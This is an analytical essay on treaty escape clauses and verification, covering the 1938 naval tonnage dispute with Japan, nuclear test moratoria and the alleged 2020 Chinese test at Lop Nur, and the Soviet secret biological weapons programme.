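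Hull gave way within weeks. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, his reply to a telegram from London of 12 March, he agreed to use Article 25 if the other parties did, though he still thought the legal position would be "less vulnerable" under Article 26. He also drafted a reason for the notice, which was that Japan's refusal "leaves no alternative" but to accept the reports that Japan was building or had authorised ships beyond the limits.

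Britain and the United States gave notice on 31 March. The British note followed the same reasoning as Hull's draft. According to United Press Association's *Navy Strength*, Britain wrote that it had to regard the reports as "substantially correct" because Japan would not deny them. The American note was similar but covered guns as well as tonnage.

This wording let the two governments meet the condition in Article 25 without evidence they considered conclusive. It also let them avoid accusing Japan of anything, since Japan had broken no treaty by keeping silent or building large ships. Japan could not challenge the reasoning through the treaty's consultations, because only the parties took part. Japan did not intend to reply to the notes, according to the Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938).

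France announced that it would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. Its representative at the March meeting, Roger Cambon, had said that Paris could not establish "with certainty" that Japan had begun such ships, and had warned of the consequences of a first departure from the treaty. The French were thinking mainly of Europe, where Germany and the Soviet Union had accepted similar limits through separate agreements with Britain. *The French Minister for Foreign Affairs (Paul-Boncour) to the American Ambassador* called the American move a "grave decision" whose effects France wished to limit.

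### Three months of bargaining

The Times of London, quoted in the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Naval Expansion* (1938), saw the waiting period as a "breathing space" in which Japan might still offer an assurance. By the end of May, according to the United Press Association's *Britain's Reply*, Britain had spent six weeks asking for some sign that Japan would keep to 35,000 tons and had received none.

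The parties made more progress with each other. The United States at first rejected any upper limit on battleship size. When the consultations opened on 12 April, the French warned that unlimited battleships would encourage European navies to build larger ships, perhaps in other classes too. Admiral Lord Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, and his colleagues argued that "any reasonable limit, even a high one" was better than none, according to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*. Britain wanted a modest figure, partly because a 45,000-ton ship meeting its requirements would have been too wide for the Royal Navy's home dockyards, according to Navy General Board.

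On 3 May Hull offered 45,000 tons as the lowest limit the United States could accept, with guns remaining at 16 inches. When the British pressed for a lower limit, Hull replied that they could accept 45,000 tons or let each power keep complete freedom. He added that the United States had agreed to a limit at all largely because of the British arguments.

The three governments signed a protocol on these terms on 30 June. In a statement printed in the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Naval Building* (1938), the First Lord of the Admiralty, Alfred Duff Cooper, admitted that the new limit was higher than Britain had wanted. Britain would build no battleship above 40,000 tons for the present, and hoped that other European navies would do the same. It signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day and was waiting for the Soviet Union's agreement. Germany could thus build battleships 10,000 tons larger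 because of reports about shipyards in Japan.

### What Japan was building

The reports were right that Japan was exceeding the limits, but badly wrong about the scale. Japan had laid the keel of the battleship Yamato in November 1937, three months before the notes reached Tokyo. It laid the keel of a sister ship, the Musashi, on 29 March 1938, two days before Britain and the United States gave notice. The Yamato displaced about 64,000 tons by the treaty's measure and carried nine 18.1-inch guns. Navy General Board gives a higher displacement, more than 69,000 tons, which is probably closer to the ship's weight with part of its fuel aboard.

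American and British officials expected the new Japanese ships to displace at least 43,000 tons, according to Navy General Board. If they took that minimum as their estimate, it was a third below the Yamato's actual displacement, which was also about 40 per cent above the new limit of 45,000 tons. The attachés' 1936 guess of 50,000 tons had been closer. The report of 18-inch gun tests had been nearly right, yet the protocol kept the limit of 16 inches. Japan's secrecy therefore served part of the purpose Noda described, since rivals knew that Japan was building something large but did not learn how large.

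It also gave Japan a head start that the waiting period did little to lengthen. The United States was free to build larger ships by the end of June 1938, but President Roosevelt did not approve the first two 45,000-ton battleships until March 1939, according to Press Association's *Reply to Japan*. The navy laid the keel of the first, the Iowa, in June 1940 and brought it into service in February 1943, 14 months after the Yamato entered service in December 1941. A right to depart from the treaty's limits without notice would have shortened that gap by at most three months.

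### An orderly response or a loophole

There is a good case that the clause encouraged restraint. It let Britain and the United States respond to a real threat without leaving the treaty, and they changed only the tonnage limit for one class of ship. The limits on cruisers, aircraft carriers and submarines stayed in place, and so did the duty to exchange information. The consultations led the United States to accept an upper limit it had at first refused, and Britain then chose to build below that limit. If the treaty had offered only withdrawal, France and Britain would have had much less chance to bargain over how far the United States exceeded the old limit.

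However, the parties treated Japan's refusal to answer as the event described in Article 25. A government that wanted to escape the treaty could do the same with any secretive outsider by asking a question it expected the outsider to refuse to answer. There are signs that the United States was looking for such an opportunity. By late 1937 its navy was considering faster and larger battleships, and the first sketches, completed early in 1938, were for ships of more than 49,000 tons. In mid-March Press Association's *Bigger Navy* carried a newspaper report that the White House had decided to use the clause whatever Britain did, and that Germany's seizure of Austria had strengthened its determination to build a powerful navy. Hull had also warned London that the United States might act alone if the talks dragged on.

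Besides Japan's silence, the governments had years of reports about ships and guns, and Japan had passed up a chance to settle the matter privately. The sceptical reading goes too far if it ignores this evidence. On balance, the governments had good grounds to believe that Japan was exceeding the limits, and they were correct. But the procedure was weak because it would have worked the same way if they had been wrong. Japanese naval circles warned in April that Japan would have to build larger ships if the Americans did. If Japan had still been keeping to 35,000 tons, the notice could have led it to build the larger ships that the notice was meant to counter.

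Article 25 would have been a better clause if it had said that a refusal to answer by a country outside the treaty would trigger it, and specified which assurances would be enough to avoid triggering it. Instead, the British Foreign Office had to improvise those terms in 1938, when the Japanese ambassador asked for them.

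## Nuclear test moratoria from 1958 to 2026

Unlike the naval powers in 1938, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had no treaty to interpret when they stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. Each relied on the others' public statements, which any of them could revise at will. Governments have since restricted testing by treaty, by unilateral declaration and by domestic law.

### The moratorium of 1958–61

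On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the Western powers stopped too, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. Before answering, President Eisenhower wanted to know whether a ban could be verified, and scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to find out. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the scientists concluded that about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to 1 kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had a force of about 15 kilotons. The scientists left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

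The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried to test in September and October. According to Time, the American and British halt required the Soviet Union to set off no explosion that Western monitoring could detect and to keep negotiating towards an inspection system. A Soviet test too small or too well hidden to detect would therefore not have released the West from its halt. Such tests were a real possibility, because shortly before the halt began, a 20-kiloton American underground test in Nevada had shown that a large test need not leave any telltale fallout.

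The Soviet Union met the condition for resumption almost at once by exploding devices on 1 and 3 November. In *Nuclear Test*, a statement to the Australian parliament, Prime Minister Menzies (1961) called this a flagrant breach of faith. The United States still said it would maintain its halt if no more tests followed, and the Soviet Union did not test again for almost three years. Detection had worked and the United States had an undisputed right to resume, but it chose to overlook the two explosions for the sake of the talks.

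In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the halt to the end of the year. Two days later the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing as long as the Western powers held off, and Britain promised not to test while the Geneva talks remained useful. But on 29 December Eisenhower announced that he would let the American commitment lapse. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) declared the United States "free to resume nuclear weapons testing" and promised to announce any resumption in advance, but did not specify how far in advance. He added that the United States would continue its weapons research, development and laboratory experiments. From January 1960, therefore, the Soviet promise still depended on American restraint, but the United States was no longer committed to it.

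Eisenhower blamed the lack of progress on Soviet experts, who he thought had refused to discuss seismic detection seriously. New American data suggested that the Geneva scientists had underestimated how hard it was to tell underground tests from earthquakes. According to Burr and Montford, this finding later proved wrong, but critics of the moratorium used it to argue that the Soviet Union could cheat. In 1960 the negotiators tried to work around the problem with a plan to ban underground tests that caused tremors above magnitude 4.75 and place smaller ones under a temporary moratorium while scientists improved their instruments. They had not yet agreed on the number of inspections or the length of this moratorium when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May. The summit that might have settled both questions then collapsed.

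### The Soviet resumption of 1961

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It cited greater international tension and the French nuclear programme. France had never joined the moratorium and had exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. The Soviet promise of 1959 had referred to "the Western powers", so Moscow had some basis for saying that its condition no longer held. However, it had kept negotiating for eighteen months after the first French test. The crisis over West Berlin and pressure from the Soviet military, which Burr and Montford also report, are likelier explanations for the timing. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told Menzies in October 1960 that he thought the suspension of tests was becoming less important.

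By 6 September the Soviet Union had exploded four devices. Menzies argued that it must have been planning the series for a long time, and that its participation in the Geneva talks had been a sham. He was defending an ally, but he was surely right about the planning, since nobody can prepare the bombs, aircraft and instruments for such a series in the two days after announcing it. It's less clear that the talks were a sham, because a government that hopes for a treaty but wants to be able to test if the talks fail will make many of the same preparations as one that has already decided to test.

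The United States had kept some readiness too. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September and the first took place ten days later, which required having bombs and a working test site already. American tests in the atmosphere did not resume until 25 April 1962. The United States was better prepared than that delay suggests, because Kennedy spent part of it offering Moscow a ban on atmospheric tests. The two countries together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

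### The treaty of 1963 and its safeguards

The governments never agreed on inspections. The Americans at first wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors there. Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would not go above three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Japan had made a similar argument in 1938, that a weaker navy needs secrecy. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which the parties could detect from outside. Underground tests remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders.

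Article IV of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, as read to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1963), gave the treaty unlimited duration and contained the supreme-interests clause that the Americans had wanted in case China tested. China first tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect, and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. France also tested in the atmosphere for years, yet no party has ever withdrawn. The parties could match any Chinese or French advance by testing underground, so they had little reason to leave. They would have had far more reason to use the clause under a total ban, which would have prohibited underground tests too.

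The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could have doomed the treaty by opposing it in the Senate. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could keep its superiority only by testing energetically in every environment. They agreed to support the treaty on conditions that became known as safeguards. The United States would run a vigorous underground test programme, maintain modern weapons laboratories, keep facilities on standby to resume the banned atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect foreign tests. The safeguards helped to win ratification and made the right to withdraw usable at short notice, but they had a serious drawback. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

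In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Two years later they applied the same limit to nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Both pledged to respect these limits before ratification, but each accused the other of cheating, which delayed the treaties' entry into force until 1990. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), published by the German research institute SWP, each country conducted about 300 more underground tests in the meantime. The two countries disagreed about the size of the explosions, not whether they were taking place. Seismologists had to estimate the size from signals that also depended on the local rock.

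### Gorbachev's one-sided halt, 1985–87

On 30 July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a moratorium from 6 August until the end of the year, and promised to extend it if the United States also stopped testing. The United States continued to test, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium, first by three months, then to August 1986 after the reactor accident at Chernobyl, and finally to the end of 1986. On 5 February 1987 the Soviet Union declared the moratorium over because the United States had not stopped, and it resumed testing on 26 February.

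Nobody needed verification to know that the trigger had occurred. The halt failed because the American government did not want to join it. In December 1985 the White House described a complete test ban as a long-term objective, for a time when nuclear deterrence would be less essential and verification much better. Gorbachev could threaten to resume testing, but this put little pressure on Washington because the United States was already testing and expected the Soviet Union to do the same.

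President Reagan wanted to improve verification of the existing 150-kiloton limit first. The day before Gorbachev announced the halt, Reagan invited Soviet experts to measure an American explosion in Nevada, and in March 1986 he offered to demonstrate a new measuring method there. The two governments agreed to such measurements only after Soviet tests had resumed. In August and September 1988, scientists from each country attended a test at the other's site. Their cooperation allowed the treaties of the 1970s to enter into force.

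### A law whose trigger has already been met

The Soviet Union conducted its last test in the Arctic on 24 October 1990, exploding eight charges with a combined yield of 70 kilotons, according to the Romanian news report *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026). The United States conducted its last in 1992. That year Congress passed a law that suspended testing and then banned American underground tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the prohibition lifts (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*).

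This is a resumption right in domestic law. Any foreign test triggers it, even one that is not by a rival and does not threaten the United States, and the law contains no procedure for restoring the ban. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. On a plain reading, the ban ended in 1998, and American governments have since refrained from testing as a matter of policy. SWP suggests that the recent allegations against China and Russia might provide a legal justification for resuming, but the president doesn't appear to need one. FAS's *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes that Congress also require the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, to certify that a test is technically necessary.

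### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The UN General Assembly endorsed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It bans nuclear explosions of any size, and 188 states have signed it. But it cannot enter into force until 44 named states with nuclear capabilities have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify Chinese and Russian compliance. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, but said it would not test unless the United States did.

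Article IX is a supreme-interests clause. According to an article-by-article analysis from FAS, it requires a statement of the extraordinary events and six months' notice, twice as much as the 1963 treaty. No state can use the clause until the treaty enters into force. Until then, signatories have only the general duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) reports that the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed in 2016 that a nuclear test would violate this duty. But the duty ends when a signatory makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, and Article 18 sets no notice period. A signatory that wanted to test could therefore free itself faster today than if the treaty were in force.

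In August 1995 President Clinton said he would be prepared to withdraw the United States from the future treaty if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify high confidence in a warhead type critical to deterrence. The United States could therefore leave the ban because one of its own warheads had aged badly, even if every other state had complied. Foreign governments could not check the secretaries' finding, because the evidence would be some of the most secret data the United States has.

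To avoid needing that exit, the United States spends $10 billion to $16 billion a year maintaining its warheads without nuclear explosions. Scientists combine computer simulations with subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States has conducted 34 of these experiments since 1992. It also keeps itself able to resume full testing. SWP cites a Clinton directive under which the NNSA could carry out a basic test with few instruments in 6 to 10 months and a fully instrumented one in 24 to 36 months. Tests to develop a new weapon would take up to five years. A government could therefore test quickly as a political response to a rival's test, but it would learn much less than from a test it had spent years preparing.

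### Trump's order to test "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that testing nuclear weapons is the Energy Department's job, not the Department of War's. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. Within days the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the planned tests as experiments without a nuclear explosion, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The United States was already conducting such experiments.

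On 17 February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, gave a more threatening interpretation of "equal basis". *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the phrase presumed a response to a standard that others had set, and that people should look to China or Russia for that standard. Yeaw ruled out huge atmospheric explosions, and left the decision and its timing to Trump.

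On this reading, the United States claimed a right to resume testing because its rivals were testing in secret, and to test on the same scale as they did. In 1958 Eisenhower's government had required an explosion that Western instruments could detect before it would resume. The new condition depended on tests too small for the international network to identify.

### The signal of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, as New START expired, US undersecretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a CTBT signatory. American officials had voiced vaguer suspicions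 since 2019 about activity at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang.

DiNanno alleged that China had used decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity. The air in the cavity cushions the blast, so less of its energy reaches the rock as seismic waves. Eleven days later, Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, some 720 km from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 signal at 09:18 GMT. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that the signal was anything but a single explosion.

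The station belongs to the International Monitoring System, a global network that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs from Vienna. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said on 6 February that the network could detect nuclear tests with yields of about 500 tons or more and had found no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day in question. After Yeaw gave the exact minute, Floyd confirmed that the network had registered two very small events, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-ton level, and he said that the data alone could not establish their cause.

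Independent researchers have been unable to settle the matter:

- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18. It had strong compressional waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, and weak shear waves, which shake it from side to side. Explosions tend to produce that pattern, but so can earthquakes, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. As Liang reports, NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.
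- Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change and found nothing conclusive either way. China might have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in the same tunnels without leaving visible traces.
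- Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed the CTBTO network's recordings for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method, which searches for signals resembling those of known events nearby. It produced 30 candidate events across a wide area around Lop Nur, where the official bulletin listed one. Most occurred at times of day that pointed to open-pit mining and other industry.

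Kitov found that the official bulletin misses many small events, so the absence of a Chinese test from it does little to undermine the American claim. But if a sensitive search finds around ten events a day, most of them probably industrial, one more small signal is weak evidence of a nuclear test.

### How large the explosion might have been

Seismologists often estimate the magnitude of an explosion in hard rock as 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons. This formula gives a magnitude of about 4.2 for 500 tons and about 2.95 for 10 tons. The State Department's estimate of 10 tons for the 2020 event, which had a magnitude of 2.75, is therefore reasonable if the rock absorbed the full force of the blast. Ten tons is a fiftieth of the 500 tons that the CTBTO says it can reliably detect.

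If the explosion was decoupled, it could have been much larger than its signal suggests. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, cited by Liang, found that the largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was by a factor of 70, in a salt cavity. For other rock, the report estimated a factor of 20 to 40. China's known underground tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, although Rodgers and Bermudez think the site's salt lake makes the area suitable for decoupling. Using the factors for other rock, SWP calculates that the 10-ton signal could have come from a nuclear explosion of 200 to 400 tons.

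SWP also argues that such a large yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the yield is large only if someone muffled the explosion in a cavity, and the main reason to think someone did is the suspicion of a secret nuclear test. Without a cavity, 10 tons of ordinary explosives could have produced the same signal.

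The second tremor is also hard to interpret. SWP treats it as a sign of decoupling, because a cavity may collapse shortly after an explosion. But Floyd's approximate locations for the two events are about 60 km apart, much too far for one cavity. The signals were so weak that these locations may be wrong, but then they can't lend much support to the collapse theory either. Yeaw spoke of one explosion and didn't explain the second event.

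### Why small underground tests are hard to identify

A seismic station records constant background vibration from wind, traffic and distant earthquakes. The usual detection method compares the signal's average strength over a short period with its average over a longer one, and registers an arrival when the ratio passes a set level. Waves from a small explosion may fade into the background before reaching most stations, which leaves seismologists with fewer recordings for locating the source, estimating its depth or comparing its compressional and shear waves from several directions.

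Small events are also far more common than large ones. The number of earthquakes typically rises about tenfold with each one-unit drop in magnitude, and mine blasts add to the total. Kitov estimates that the CTBTO's catalogue for the region around Lop Nur is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0, and a lower threshold would add many false alarms.

Known test sites are a partial exception, because seismologists can search for patterns recorded from earlier explosions there. A 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, cited by Liang, suggests that this may let the network detect underground explosions of a few tons or less. National intelligence agencies also have other instruments. Yeaw declined to tell a reporter whether the United States had evidence beyond the public seismic readings, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

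Even a perfect seismic recording may not distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one, but radioactive gases can. Kitov notes that gas may escape through cracks in hard rock even when the explosion is seismically hidden, whereas thick salt can seal it in. A cavity of about 20 metres in radius could hide an explosion of roughly 1 kiloton, but a tester would first have to remove more than 33,000 cubic metres of rock, and satellites might detect the excavation.

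Analysts also disagree about what counts as a test. The treaty text doesn't define a nuclear explosion. Liang writes that the negotiators all understood it to mean any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez object that no agreed definition exists and that the line is technically hard to draw. Seismographs can't show whether an experiment near that line has crossed it. A subcritical experiment releases fission energy equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT, and one that accidentally goes slightly supercritical may look the same from outside the tunnel.

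### China's charge of a pretext

China called the accusation "completely groundless", and its foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called it a "fabrication of pretexts" for American tests. The timing gives the claim about pretexts some support. Trump had ordered the resumption of testing three months before his officials named the date of a Chinese test, which they said had taken place more than five years earlier. DiNanno mentioned Trump's order immediately before he described the alleged tests.

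But the State Department had reported its concerns in August 2019, ten months before the alleged explosion and long before Trump's order. China also has a motive to test, because it is expanding its arsenal and has declared only 45 tests, against 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. The National Academies judged that explosions under 100 tons could help a state check warhead safety and develop simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help it improve its designs. Rodgers and Bermudez add two less threatening possibilities. China might have been studying how to detect other countries' hidden tests, or a safety experiment might have produced an unplanned nuclear yield, as happened in the United States in the 1950s.

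These facts are consistent with either interpretation, because a sincere suspicion can also be convenient. SWP argues that continued Chinese silence would provide "strong grounds" for concluding that the event was a secret test. Britain and the United States drew a similar inference from Japan's silence in 1938 and happened to be right, but Japan could have had other reasons for secrecy, and China may too. China's refusal of an earlier invitation is slightly stronger evidence. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to the Nevada test site, and China and Russia declined. Accepting would not have exposed any Chinese secrets, though it might have created pressure on China to invite observers in return.

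If the CTBT were in force, the United States could request an on-site inspection. The treaty is not in force partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Even if it had been, an inspection in 2026 would have come too late, since the short-lived gases that inspectors look for would have decayed years earlier. Yeaw dismissed the treaty as "a fig leaf" if the organization behind it could not detect tests that were still useful to weapons designers. That criticism is fair when applied to the seismic network alone, but the treaty's drafters added inspections because instruments would not be enough.

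Rodgers and Bermudez suggest reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese sites. If the American government insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement that allowed very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. This revives the negotiators' idea from 1960 of banning the tests that instruments could identify and dealing with the rest separately. Such an agreement would make violations much easier to prove, but it would also legalize explosions large enough to help China improve its warheads, and Chinese designers have more to learn from them than American designers do.

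### Whether anyone has tested by December 2026

No state has announced a nuclear explosion since North Korea's test in September 2017, and no independent body has confirmed a secret one. The United States had not resumed explosive testing by early December 2026, although under the readiness times in Clinton's directive it could have carried out a basic test by about August if it had begun preparing when Trump gave his order. In *The CTBT at 30*, a September 2026 speech, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball said the government had taken no active steps to resume testing that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

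The United States set off a large underground explosion in Nevada using conventional explosives. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported on 1 October that the aim was to help detect the kind of test that China was accused of. The NNSA had prepared a large cavity about 300 metres down, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Experiments like this should make smaller nuclear tests detectable, but the Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role* had warned that other countries might mistake a chemical explosion or subcritical experiment at a test site for a banned nuclear test, and consider resuming their own. At a CTBTO meeting in November, Iran's delegate complained that American work of this kind undermined confidence in verification,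 as Mehr News' *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* reports.

Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organizations in Vienna, said in mid-November that if the United States or any other state tested, Russia should take "appropriate and proportionate" countermeasures, and that it would be too optimistic to rule out a resumption of testing. An American test meant to match a secret Chinese one would thus give Russia an open and undeniable reason to test as well. On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

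## The 1972 biological weapons ban and the Soviet secret programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans plants that make germ weapons, but it gives nobody the right to inspect them, and any party can leave on three months' notice. A plant that brews anthrax bacteria can pass for a vaccine factory, so it is harder to detect than an underground nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground for hundreds of kilometres. The Soviet Union stayed in the treaty while it built the largest germ weapons programme in history.

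### What the convention bans and allows

Under Article I, in the text published by NTI, parties undertake "never in any circumstance" to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs or toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This rules out the right of retaliation that many states had reserved under the Geneva Protocol, but still allows vaccines, treatments and defensive research. A flask of plague bacteria may therefore be legal or illegal depending on why the laboratory keeps it.

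Britain's original draft included a ban on research and a system of on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final wording (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Under the final text, a party that suspects a breach can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

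Article XIII of the convention, as printed in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), is a supreme-interests clause with the same notice requirements as the NPT's. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and receive ratifications. All three had to ratify before the convention could take effect, so the Soviet Union could also have blocked it by not ratifying. It did ratify, and the convention entered into force in March 1975.

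### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme dated from 1928, but by the late 1960s it was producing so little that some commanders considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits its revival to General Yefim Smirnov, who ran it, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which Soviet science lagged badly because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. He supposedly said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal.

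According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which posed as part of the civilian drug industry but reported to the military. Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health together ran 40 to 50 facilities. A review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* in Strategic Studies Quarterly puts the total staff at 65,000. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, though its bombers could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. Leitenberg concludes that the targets must have been in Europe and China.

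Seven or eight of the plants were ready to begin making germ weapons within a year of an order, and together they could make thousands of tons. They were a standby capability, like the nuclear test sites that the United States kept ready after 1963, but the United States had announced that it was doing so.

### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond. At least 68 people died, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but the explanation was plausible because people can catch anthrax from infected animals, and the disease was still killing thousands of Soviet livestock a year in 1960.

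Officials defended this story for more than a decade, partly because each denial made it harder to admit the truth later. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes internal papers that record a dispute over the story in January 1990. The Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict the government's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

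Britain already knew about the programme by then, because Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, had defected there in October 1989 and described the whole system. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. That August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to meet the American secretary of state with talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen Western appeals to Soviet leaders between May 1990 and July 1991, all of which failed. British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious.

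A second senior defector, Biopreparat's former deputy director Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992. In *Biohazard*, he writes that Russia has since destroyed its stockpile, but that the knowledge gained in its laboratories has spread to other governments and to terrorists.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president after the Soviet Union broke up, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and had violated the convention, and he ordered it closed. That September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open its military biological facilities to visits, but the talks on how to do so dragged on until 1996 and then stopped. Three military institutes remain closed to outsiders. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and says that all the Soviet work was defensive.

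### Why hide when leaving was easy

Leaving the treaty openly would have required only three months' written notice, but it would have defeated much of the programme's purpose. Zilinskas argues that Soviet generals wanted the advantage of surprise, since an enemy that had never heard of a new strain would have no vaccine against it. An announced withdrawal would have prompted the Americans to look for vaccines, and might have persuaded them to make biological weapons again. It would also have damaged relations with the West at a bad time. Brezhnev reportedly told colleagues in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" because they needed Western credits and technology.

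Secrecy also had a drawback, because a weapon can't deter countries that don't know about it. But Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret among six factors behind the Soviet decision, and the treaty, which had no inspections, did nothing to lower that chance.

Suppose a government would lose 10 units of money, trade and security by leaving the treaty openly, 2 by hiding a programme, and another 20 if the programme were exposed. Hiding then has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of exposure is below 40 per cent. If exposure would add a loss of only 8, hiding is no worse than leaving even when the government is certain to be caught.

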